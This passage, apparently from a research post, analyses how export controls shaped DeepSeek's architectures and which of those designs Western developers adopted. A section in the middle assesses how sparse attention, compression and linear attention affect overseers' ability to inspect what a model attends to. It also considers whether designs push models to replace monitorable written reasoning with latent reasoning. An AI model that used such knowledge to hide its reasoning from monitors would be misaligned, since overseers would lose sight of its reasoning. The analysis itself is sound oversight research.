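Such a study would be difficult. The obvious method is to compare how Chinese and Western designs changed after October 2022. Suppose the share of new models using a certain technique rose from 20 to 70 per cent in China and from 20 to 50 per cent in the West. The estimated effect of the controls would be 20 percentage points. But if Western developers had copied the technique from Chinese models, the true effect would be larger. And if only five Chinese companies released such models, one company's decision would change the result by 20 points, as much as the estimate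 itself. ChatGPT also came out less than two months after the first rule and changed what developers everywhere were building.

The controls probably influenced how DeepSeek distributed its calculations across chips more than what its models calculate. They may also have made efficiency more urgent and so brought MLA and 8-bit training forward, perhaps by a year. A richer company could have bought more chips instead of having its engineers find ways to use fewer. It seems much less likely that DeepSeek would have built an ordinary dense transformer if it had been free to buy H100s.

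### Whether the designs are easier to oversee

The export controls did not reward designs for being easy to oversee, and the results for oversight are mixed. Limited routing and 8-bit arithmetic have no obvious effect on what an overseer can see. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) also hides little, because anyone with the weights can recover the keys and values from the compressed list.

Sparse attention could help a little. The indexer lists exactly which tokens each layer attended to, so a researcher can rule out the rest as direct influences on that layer, although their information may still arrive through other tokens. V4's compression removes some of this advantage, because one stored entry can mix 128 tokens. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that these entries are no longer independent records of single tokens.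 Linear attention is probably worse, since every token alters the same table and later tokens partly overwrite what earlier ones stored.

None of these techniques passes a model's internal numbers back to the bottom layer in place of written text, so the model still has to write out long chains of reasoning. V4's high opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research attributed to trivial calculations, probably comes partly from how the model combines information between layers. To keep training stable, V4 rescales the rows and columns of a small table 20 times in succession. This takes about 120 sequential operations for a four-by-four table, more than the 93 for a whole layer in the earlier example.

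The largest benefit for oversight may be that long texts take less computation. At a context length of a million tokens, V4 can write 3.7 times as many tokens as V3.2 with the same computation. This weakens the incentive to replace written reasoning with latent reasoning. DeepSeek wanted the savings for longer tasks and more reasoning, so the benefit for oversight was accidental. But monitoring the extra text will take more resources.

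### What Western developers adopted

Mistral adopted the most from DeepSeek. Its Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has an architecture very close to DeepSeek-V3's, including MLA. Meta switched from dense models to a mixture of experts with Llama 4, a few months after V3 came out, and *LIMINAL* (2025) notes the similarity between the two models. But Western companies had used mixtures of experts for years, so DeepSeek's success may only have persuaded Meta to switch sooner.

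Researchers have also adopted the newer techniques, helped by the wide use of Chinese open models in science. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding DeepSeek's indexer to four of Meta's Llama 3 models. In *Complex KDA* (2026), a team with European public funding and access to several European supercomputers extended Moonshot's linear attention.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their leading models for outsiders to tell whether the models use MLA or DeepSeek's form of sparse attention. But DeepSeek has certainly drawn on OpenAI's work, which it cites as one of its sources for V4's "attention sink". This technique lets an attention head ignore the earlier text when nothing in it is relevant.
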